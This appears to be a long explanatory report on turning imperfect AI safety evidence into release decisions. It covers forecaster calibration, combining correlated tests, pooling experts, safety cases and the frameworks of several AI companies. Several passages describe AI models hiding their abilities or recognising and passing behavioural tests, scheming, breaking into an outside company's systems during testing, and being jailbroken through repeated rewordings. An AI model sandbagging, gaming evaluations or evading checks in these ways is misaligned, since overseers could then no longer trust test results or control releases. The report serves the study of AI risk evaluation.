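The laboratory trial also tested the expert judgment used to fill gaps in risk models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

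| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Virologists (median) | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| All forecasters (median) | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. A developer that used the overall median prediction in a risk model would have assumed that AI more than doubled novices' success.

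### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

With enough forecasts of this kind, a developer can measure a forecaster's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to dangerous models than to acceptable ones. In the running example, one model in ten is dangerous, so a forecaster who said "10 percent" about every model would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the developer decide which ones to release.

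The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both qualities. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the model turns out to be dangerous and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to divide it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how common dangerous models are, and here it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The other two parts are calculated by grouping models that received the same forecast. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and its actual frequency of dangerous models. Resolution, which reflects discrimination, is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall 10 percent.

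| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 10 percent about every model | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Says 2.4 percent after a pass and 47 percent after a fail | 0 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Says 1 percent after a pass and 30 percent after a fail | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.067 |

A developer with a long enough record of the last forecaster's answers could correct them by treating "1 percent" as 2.4 percent and "30 percent" as 47 percent. No similar correction would work for the first forecaster, whose answers contain no information about individual models.

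The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect the best score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but says p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is lowest when p equals q. A rule that simply used the distance between forecast and outcome would not be proper. A forecaster who believed the probability was 6 percent would expect a score of about 0.11 for reporting 6 percent and 0.06 for reporting zero, and so would do better by calling the danger impossible.

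### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a forecaster gives each model in a group a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, but 6 percent of them are. Since 2 percent is below the decision threshold of 4.8 percent, the developer releases them. The expected loss is 0.06 × 100 = 6.0 units per model, while the expected loss from holding them back would have been 0.94 × 5 = 4.7 units.

This error adds only 0.04² = 0.0016 to the Brier score, a penalty too small to do much to deter a forecaster who wanted the models released. Saying 20 percent when the frequency is 60 percent adds 0.16, a hundred times as much, but does not change the decision, because the developer would hold the models back in either case. A developer should therefore pay most attention to calibration near its decision threshold, and should not choose forecasters by their overall Brier scores alone.

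Detecting such an error takes many cases. If the forecaster gave each of 50 models a 2 percent chance of being dangerous and the true rate was 6 percent, there would still be a 19 percent chance that at most one was dangerous, and the forecasts would then look well calibrated.

### Catastrophes cannot be scored directly

Nobody will have 50 comparable catastrophes to check forecasts against. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, we will have almost no evidence about who was right, because even at 1 percent a year, an outbreak would happen only about once a century.

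Forecasters can instead be scored on questions that have answers sooner, such as the result of the laboratory trial. But this did little to settle how likely an outbreak is. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak probability of 0.18 percent, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent. After learning the trial results, 30 of the 65 people who answered a second survey did not change their outbreak forecast. The forecasts did become more alike, but the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so they may have been following the group.

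Skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. The superforecasters' results suggest that general forecasting skill is useful in an unfamiliar technical field, but this was a single trial. It also tested whether people could tell a 5 percent chance from a 30 percent chance, and people who can do that may not be able to tell one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand.

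Scoring the intermediate steps of an attack keeps the questions closer to the harm. One of the ransomware models predicts many more attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark based on real security flaws. Murray and colleagues expect security companies to be able to notice the increase, so the prediction could be proved wrong.

Small errors in the estimates for each step can still compound into a large one. If an attack has five steps and experts give each a 50 percent chance when the true figure is 60 percent, they will put the chance of overall success at 3.1 percent instead of 7.8 percent. The errors may also have a common cause, such as a model hiding its abilities during testing, which would make the estimates for every step too low.

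Near misses are another substitute. Forecasters could predict how many times in the next six months an AI model will break into an outside company's systems during testing, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Such incidents involve real systems and happen more often than catastrophes. But nobody knows what fraction of them would turn into catastrophes, and the number could fall just because companies were reporting fewer.

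Enough cyber incidents have occurred for the intermediate steps to provide a useful check, but for biological attacks, little evidence connects success in a laboratory trial with the probability of an outbreak. A forecaster's good record on related questions is a reason to prefer their estimate to another forecaster's, but it is weak evidence that the estimate is even within a factor of ten of the truth.

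### Are rough numbers better than none?

Supporters of rough numbers argue that giving them makes people judge more carefully. Murray and colleagues point out that it is hard to refute a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cybercrime, but easy to check a prediction that damage will rise tenfold. Comparing numerical estimates can also show what people disagree about. Both groups in the Cybench pilot were told what the AI could do, so their estimates must have differed because they disagreed about how much this would help real criminals.

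Critics object that the numbers give false precision. A probability of 6.3 percent looks like a measurement even if it comes from multiplying ten guesses. In two of the nine cyberattack scenarios, the calculations misleadingly implied that the best AI of 2025 would reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts had left out the unlikely but very large values in the baseline ranges, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

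Critics are right that an estimated probability of harm should not be used to certify a model as safe. The estimate is more trustworthy for comparing two ways of releasing the same model, because many of the errors affect both estimates equally. Deciding without an estimate would still involve guesswork, and if a company publishes its estimate and the assumptions behind it, other people can at least challenge them.

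### When a range includes the decision threshold

A range is a compromise between giving a single number and giving none. The experts in the cyberattack studies gave their lowest and highest plausible values and said how confident they were that the true value was in between. Such ranges can be checked, because about nine in ten of those given with 90 percent confidence should contain the true value. Other researchers have proposed broad bands that each cover about a factor of ten.

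If the whole range is on one side of the decision threshold, the developer doesn't need a more exact figure. Suppose instead that experts put a model's probability of danger at 2 to 8 percent, a range that includes the 4.8 percent threshold. If the developer considers every value in the range equally likely, it should use the average, 5 percent. The expected loss is then 5.0 units if it releases the model and 4.75 if it holds the model back, so it should narrowly prefer to hold it back.

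When the range is wide, the average can be well above the experts' best guess. For a range from 0.5 to 20 percent, experts who think in multiples might guess 3.2 percent, because it is about six times the lowest value and a sixth of the highest. That guess would suggest releasing the model. But if the probability is as likely to be between 1 and 2 percent as between 5 and 10 percent, and so on across the range, the average is 5.3 percent and the developer should hold back the model.

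If people can't agree on how likely each possible probability of harm is, they can compare the worst mistake under each decision. With a range of 2 to 8 percent, releasing the model loses 3.4 units more than holding it back if the probability is 8 percent. Holding it back loses 2.9 units more than releasing it if the probability is 2 percent. This comparison also slightly favors holding the model back, because the worst loss from doing so is smaller.

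The developer could also try to narrow the range. If the probability were equally likely to be 2 or 8 percent, finding out which would reduce the expected loss from 4.75 to 3.3 units. A study that could determine this would therefore be worth doing if the study and any delay it caused added no more than 1.45 units of loss.

A restricted release may make that study unnecessary. With the losses used earlier, restricting the model is the best choice at any probability from 1.4 to 11.8 percent, which includes the range from 2 to 8 percent. At 5 percent, a restricted release has an expected loss of 2.45 units, about half the loss from holding the model back. The wider range from 0.5 to 20 percent extends past both limits, so with that range more evidence could still change the decision.

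## Combining several imperfect pieces of evidence

A developer usually has several results for the same model. Suppose the developer in the running example uses two tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. It then has to decide what to do with a model that passes one test and fails the other, and estimate how much a second pass adds to the evidence from the first.

### Hold back after one failure or two?

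A strict rule holds back any model that fails either test. If the tests' errors are independent, a dangerous model passes both tests 4 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.20), so the rule has a sensitivity of 0.96. An acceptable model passes both 81 percent of the time, so the specificity is 0.81. A lenient rule holds back only models that fail both tests.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected loss, first model (prior 10 percent) | Expected loss, second model (prior 1 percent) |
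|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.70 |
| Hold back if either fails | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| Hold back only if both fail | 0.64 | 0.99 | 3.65 | 0.41 |

The two rules differ only when the results are split. For the first model, a split result means a 16 percent probability of danger, above the decision threshold of 4.8 percent, so the strict rule is better. For the second model, the probability is only 1.8 percent, so the lenient rule is better. Higher losses from a bad release favor the strict rule, which is better for the first model at loss ratios above about 5 and for the second at ratios above about 56.

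Under the strict rule, a developer blocks more acceptable models as it adds tests. With ten independent tests like these, 65 percent of acceptable models would fail at least one. A developer that runs dozens of tests and blocks a model after any failure will probably block nearly every model or start finding reasons to dismiss failures.

### When tests miss the same models

If the errors are independent, a model that passes both tests has a 0.55 percent probability of being dangerous. But suppose dangerous models pass both tests 15 percent of the time instead of 4 percent, while each test on its own still misses 20 percent of them. The second test then catches only a quarter of the dangerous models that the first one missed. The probability of danger is about 2.0 percent after two passes, hardly better than the 2.4 percent after one. Adding the second test reduces the expected loss by only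 0.1 units, compared with 1.2 if the errors were independent.

The developer can look for this problem by running both tests on the same positive controls. Out of 100 controls, about 4 would pass both tests if the errors were independent, and about 15 would in the second case. With only 20 controls, the expected numbers are about 1 and 3, which are hard to tell apart.

A shared cause of error can limit what any number of tests can prove. Suppose 10 percent of dangerous models recognize every behavioral test and then pass as often as acceptable models do. Suppose also that each test catches enough of the other dangerous models to keep its overall sensitivity at 0.80, and that the tests' errors are otherwise independent.

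| Tests passed | Probability of danger if errors are independent | Probability of danger if 10 percent of dangerous models recognize every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 2 | 0.55 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 3 | 0.12 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 5 | 0.006 percent | 1.1 percent |

More passes would never bring the figure in the last column below 1.1 percent. At a loss ratio of 100, the decision threshold is 1.0 percent, so these tests could never justify release. A developer that assumed independence would think two passes were enough.

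A weaker test that works differently can be more useful than another behavioral test. Suppose a check of the model's internal activity catches only 60 percent of dangerous models, whether or not they recognize that they are being tested, and wrongly fails 10 percent of acceptable ones. If a model has already passed two behavioral tests, passing this check would lower the probability that it is dangerous from 1.3 to 0.6 percent, while passing a third behavioral test would lower it only to 1.1 percent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that new evidence generally adds most to a claim when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but not if the claim is true.

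### Likelihood ratios and Bayesian networks

A developer can combine different kinds of evidence, such as a hacking score, a red-teaming campaign and a set of staff reports, by converting each into a likelihood ratio and multiplying the prior odds by all the ratios. This gives the right answer if the results are independent among dangerous models and among safe ones. Otherwise, each ratio has to take account of the results already counted. For example, if 20 percent of dangerous models pass each of two tests and 15 percent pass both, then 75 percent of the dangerous models that pass the first test also pass the second. If 90 percent of safe models pass the second test whether or not they passed the first, the second pass has a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 0.83. Assuming independence would give 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 0.22.

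These conditional ratios are hard to estimate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but did not report any, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They instead used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

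They also thought the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Multiplying likelihood ratios can't fix that weakness, because if a task has little to do with the danger, its ratio should be close to 1 however badly the model performs.

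A Bayesian network handles dependence more explicitly. It is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities. In the example above, the developer would draw arrows from "dangerous" and "recognizes tests" to each behavioral result, but only from "dangerous" to the result of the internal check. The network would then give the figures in the last column of the example's table.

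The method assumes that the diagram includes every important common cause. If nobody thinks of test recognition, the network will treat the behavioral results as independent, and its estimate will be as overconfident as one from simple multiplication. The method also needs many probabilities. A result with four yes-or-no causes requires one for each of their 16 combinations, and for a new AI model most of these would be guesses.

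### Pooling expert opinions

When experts give different probabilities, a developer can combine them in two common ways. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, giving some experts more weight if they deserve more trust. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds.

| Three experts' probabilities of danger | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2 and 20 percent | 7.5 percent | 2.9 percent |
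| 0.001, 2 and 20 percent | 7.3 percent | 0.4 percent |

In the first row, the developer would hold the model back under linear pooling and release it under logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling makes sense if one expert is right and nobody knows which. With logarithmic pooling, if the weights are fixed and add up to 1, experts who all learn a new test result get the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. But one extremely confident expert can dominate the logarithmic result, as the second row shows, and an expert who says zero forces it to zero. This is a good reason to prefer linear pooling when estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

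Neither method accounts for what evidence each expert has. Suppose two teams start with a prior of 10 percent, each sees the same model pass a different test, and each reports a 2.4 percent probability that the model is dangerous. Any average of their answers is 2.4 percent. If the tests' errors are independent, the correct answer is 0.55 percent, because each team has evidence the other lacks. If both teams had seen the same test, 2.4 percent would be correct. A developer should therefore ask experts for their evidence as well as their probabilities.

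Barrett and colleagues pooled the opinions of 50 experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The experts answered in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the previous answers before each new round. The final forecast was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, these forecasts were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts.

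The researchers then asked the experts, all copies of one model, about possible flaws in an argument about cyber risk. The experts gave a 68 percent probability that aggregated scores would miss real capabilities, with a standard deviation of only 5 points across ten runs. The method is therefore repeatable, but copies of one model could all make the same mistake. Weighting the experts by consistency would also favor one who was consistently wrong.

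### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence, including test results, formal proofs, expert judgment and records from operation. A developer can therefore use evidence that has no obvious likelihood ratio, such as the fact that an agent has no access to a critical system.

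This approach assumes that the smaller claims together imply the main one. It fails if the argument omits a route to harm. For example, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument could not tell whether it covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

Barrett and colleagues worked out how confident a developer could be in one part of a safety case for cyberattacks, the claim that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days of the attack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and shut down the AI within another day. Each step needed evidence and an assumption linking the evidence to the claim, such as that a shutdown drill was realistic. The argument also assumed that the steps would follow each other without delay, so it had seven components in all.

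They used two ways of calculating the overall confidence:

- the product method multiplies the probabilities of all the components
- the sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1

With made-up probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent for the evidence for the three steps, and further doubts about the assumptions, multiplying the probabilities gave about 20 percent confidence in the overall claim. Adding up the doubts gave a total above 1, and therefore zero confidence. To reach 95 percent confidence under either method, each of the seven components would need to be about 99.3 percent certain. With 70 components, each would need to be about 99.93 percent.

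Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but only the product method does. The probability that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a valid lower limit on the probability that every component is right, however the components are related.

In a safety case, dependence raises confidence in a claim that needs several components to hold, and lowers confidence in a claim that any one of several arguments could establish. If a claim needs three components that are each 90 percent certain, overall confidence is 73 percent if they are independent and 90 percent if they are all right or all wrong together. If either of two arguments would be enough, and each is 90 percent certain, confidence is 99 percent if they are independent but only 90 percent if they are both right or both wrong together.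 An unnoticed common cause is therefore most harmful to a developer that relies on backup arguments.

### Looking for reasons the argument could be wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of critical systems, emphasize searching for flaws more than calculating confidence. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the people making the safety case first build an argument in which each step follows logically from the steps that support it. They and outside challengers then look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the link between the two. For example, evidence that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure is a defeater for the claim that a successful shutdown drill is realistic.

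The team making the argument must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. Until it does, the claim the defeater affects is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on that one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want the finished argument to be so strong that nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters the team has dealt with. This is sensible only if the team searched seriously for defeaters, since it could easily list many weak objections and refute them all.

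Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, since high confidence after a test may come mostly from those earlier beliefs. They think adding a second, independently developed component as a backup probably makes a system much safer, but does less for confidence in its safety, because engineers can't simply assume that the two will fail independently.

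### A claim of less than 1 in 10,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports a trial of this approach in August 2026. The researchers invented a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the robots' software. The main claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm meant losses above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

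The team divided this limit among different sources of harm:

- human malice: 1 in 20,000
- mistakes by the agent: 1 in 40,000
- scheming by the agent: 1 in 40,000

These limits add up to 1 in 10,000. To avoid counting harms twice, the team assigned each scenario to its main cause, but it had not tested this rule on scenarios with several causes. The limit for scheming, 1 in 40,000, had to cover both dangerous robot code and direct attacks on the company's systems, but the draft gave all of it to the robot code.

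Three safeguards were supposed to keep harm from the code below this limit: the agent's lack of scheming ability, reviews of its code and physical limits on the robots. But the team had not derived the target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident it was of meeting that target. It acknowledged that it had not ruled out different parts of the code review failing together. If the agent helped write the checking tools, for example, they might all miss the same flaws. Two of the claims about the agent's abilities also relied on the same kind of test.

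Most of the evidence for the new controls did not exist yet, so 1 in 10,000 was only a target. The team eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. This was useful because it kept the team from using an unfinished argument to justify deployment.

A developer would need to be very confident in even a finished argument for such a low probability. Suppose the developer is 95 percent sure of an argument that the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, and thinks the probability would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall probability is about 1 in 1,700. Over 80 percent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the developer would gain more from checking the argument than from lowering the 1 in 10,000.

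### Can anyone measure confidence in an argument?

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, made the best-known criticism of these calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They wrote in the abstract that they knew of little evidence that any of the proposed methods they examined would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that the methods sometimes gave implausible results. Many practitioners share these doubts. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

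Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they apply numbers only to arguments they have already judged sound, and that their calculations are deliberately conservative. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about their software, explains that the calculated doubt helps assessors find weak parts of an argument and compare arguments, but does not determine the overall decision.

This reply justifies using the numbers to decide where to look next, but it does not answer the NASA researchers' main point. Nobody has shown that claims given 95 percent confidence are true about 95 percent of the time. Being conservative does not fully solve the problem either. Both methods reduce confidence whenever authors add an uncertain component, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a superficial one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result upward to correct for this, but Barrett and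 colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

### When results conflict

Dependence between the tests also changes how to interpret a split result. If dangerous models pass both tests 15 percent of the time, the first model's probability of danger after one pass and one fail is 5.8 percent instead of 16 percent, because both tests would usually give the same result for a dangerous model. Either way, the developer should hold the model back or find out why the results differ. If one team had better tools and more time to bring out the model's abilities, its fail should count for more than the other team's pass.

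Many passes can outweigh one unexplained failure. If 10 percent of acceptable models would fail the last test, the first model has a 0.05 percent probability of being dangerous after five passes and one failure on independent tests. Testers may be able to rule out a false alarm by reproducing the failure, checking for leaked answers and confirming that the attack works on real software. A failure confirmed in this way outweighs the five passes if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 acceptable models would produce one, compared with 80 percent of dangerous models. In that case, the developer should hold the model back.

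A single example is even stronger evidence against a claim that something cannot happen. Google DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. That exceeds the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe harm, so the example refutes the premise as worded. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, fell below that threshold. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence about how likely sabotage is.

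### When results are missing

A missing test result can mean different things. Suppose a company publishes one pass for the first model and says nothing about a second, independent test. If it never ran the second test, the probability of danger is 2.4 percent. But if it ran both tests and would have published two passes, the model must have failed the second, and the probability is 16 percent. Outsiders therefore need a list of the tests that a company planned and ran, even if some details have to stay confidential.

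### Why averaging across hazards hides the worst one

Companies test for several kinds of harm, and averaging the results can hide a serious danger. Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous is 0.5 percent for hacking, 12 percent for biology and 1 percent for manipulation. The average is 4.5 percent, just below the decision threshold of 4.8 percent, so averaging would favor release. But the probability that the model is dangerous in at least one of these ways is at least 12 percent. If each danger would cause a loss of 100 units, releasing the model has an expected loss of 13.5 units, compared with about 4.3 for holding it back.

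Looking only at the worst hazard can also mislead. If a model has ten independent hazards, each with a 1 percent probability of danger, every one is below the threshold. But releasing the model has an expected loss of 10 units, about twice the loss from holding it back. The developer should multiply each hazard's probability by the damage it would do, then add up the results.

Keeping the hazards separate also shows which restriction would help. In the example with three hazards, suppose a filter prevents 90 percent of the harm from biology and causes legitimate users a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss from release then falls from 13.5 to about 3.6 units, so releasing the model with the filter is better than holding it back.

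## How AI companies turn evidence into release decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written and published their own rules for turning safety evidence into a decision about a model. They also produce most of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and found that 68 percent were internal. Developers also funded some of the outside groups that helped test their models.

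### What triggers safeguards and who decides

All three companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

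| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses one of four thresholds | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A model reaches a critical capability level |
| Main evidence | A risk report every three to six months | A report on capabilities, then one on safeguards | Early-warning tests, then a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

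OpenAI tests capabilities in two stages. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score at which a model may have reached a threshold. If a model stays below those scores, the advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

A deep dive done only on models that fail the automated tests can remove false alarms, but it can't find dangerous models that the tests missed. If the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and the deep dive confirms 95 percent of those, together they catch 76 percent. OpenAI reduces this problem by letting the group order a deep dive whenever it wants more evidence, and by treating the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

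Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with every release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The risk reports have to cover capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a similar range of evidence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it combines threat models, tests against the critical capability levels and independent outside testing. It also considers whether the model recognized that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose.

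### Thresholds written in words

A model has High biological capability under OpenAI's framework if it gives people with basic training "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's closest threshold covers systems that can "significantly" help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

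Neither company attaches a number to these words, so even a good uplift study may not settle the question. A company could read the inconclusive laboratory trial described earlier as evidence of meaningful help, as a failure to demonstrate help, or as a reason to run a larger trial.

OpenAI's fixed baseline is useful because small increases in risk can add up. If each model made an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, no single step might seem meaningful, but ten steps would multiply the chance of success by 2.6. For new weapons, Anthropic similarly compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

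Thresholds for automated research are even harder to define. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably part of the reason. The company has revised this definition twice since February 2026. Under the latest wording, a model that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not cross the threshold, however much it contributes.

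OpenAI's High level requires much less than Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches High if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had reached this level. The same model might not cross Anthropic's threshold, so crossing a threshold can mean very different things at different companies.

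It is just as vague how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but its framework sets no acceptable probability for that harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version better structured than its predecessor, but objects that the safeguards sections commit the company to little because they generally don't specify the level of assurance required.

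### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels with specific lists of controls and set out if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would not continue to train or deploy it without the matching safeguards.

Anthropic found some details of its policy hard to follow. After a year under it, the company reviewed its compliance and listed several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

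In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The rewrite of February 2026 ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendation for the industry is that each developer make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. Anthropic expects to meet some of these industry standards, but it will not promise to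 follow all of them on its own.

It gives two main reasons. First, if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Second, nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a future model is dangerous or which controls will make it safe, so a fixed list of tests and controls would be too rigid.

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic has given up a binding line just as its models are becoming more dangerous. The new policy requires it to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research:

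- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Neither rule applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to release would be strongest. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists.

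In Anthropic's defense, the old line was not entirely fixed, because the company could amend it. In 2024, it downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint after deciding that the capability did not require stronger safeguards at the level first chosen. Anthropic can also still stop voluntarily, as it did when it delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks.

Outsiders can see when a company breaks a rule, but they can rarely tell when it should have used its discretion. In exchange for that discretion, Anthropic offers more disclosure. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and to show the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. It will also hire a third party about once a year to check that it followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. These measures make a bad argument easier to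 spot, but they don't oblige the company to hold back a model when the argument fails. Giving up a fixed rule is therefore a real loss, because such rules are most useful when the decision-maker has a strong incentive to misread the evidence.

### When a rival has already taken the risk

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve a risk report if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

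The comparison can greatly change the decision threshold. Suppose a rival's model in the running example would cause 80 of the 100 units of harm anyway. The developer could then count only 20 units, which would raise its threshold from 4.8 to 20 percent and lead it to release the first model untested.

Companies can each calculate their added harm correctly and still produce a bad result together. If one dangerous model causes 100 units of harm and a second raises the total to 120, each company can treat the other's release as inevitable and count only 20. Together they would account for 40 of the 120 units. Anthropic has adopted a requirement to report absolute risk, which at least shows the total.

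### A numerical limit

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, set a limit that needs much less interpretation. Under the risk management framework it published in August 2025, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also set a limit for honesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to make false statements.

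Outsiders with the same queries can easily check a clear threshold like this, but it applies to single requests. If a model answers just under 5 percent of the queries, someone who tries 14 different wordings has about an even chance of getting an answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

The rate also depends on who wrote the queries. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests. The remaining 8.5 percent would exceed xAI's limit, but testers had designed all the requests to get around refusals. A less robust model could easily score better on plainly worded requests.

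Finally, the limit does not account for how useful the answers would be to an attacker. A weak model that gave useless advice to 10 percent of restricted queries would fail, while a highly capable one that gave working instructions to 4 percent would pass. The limit makes the decision easy to enforce, but it does not measure risk.

### When a company "cannot rule out" danger

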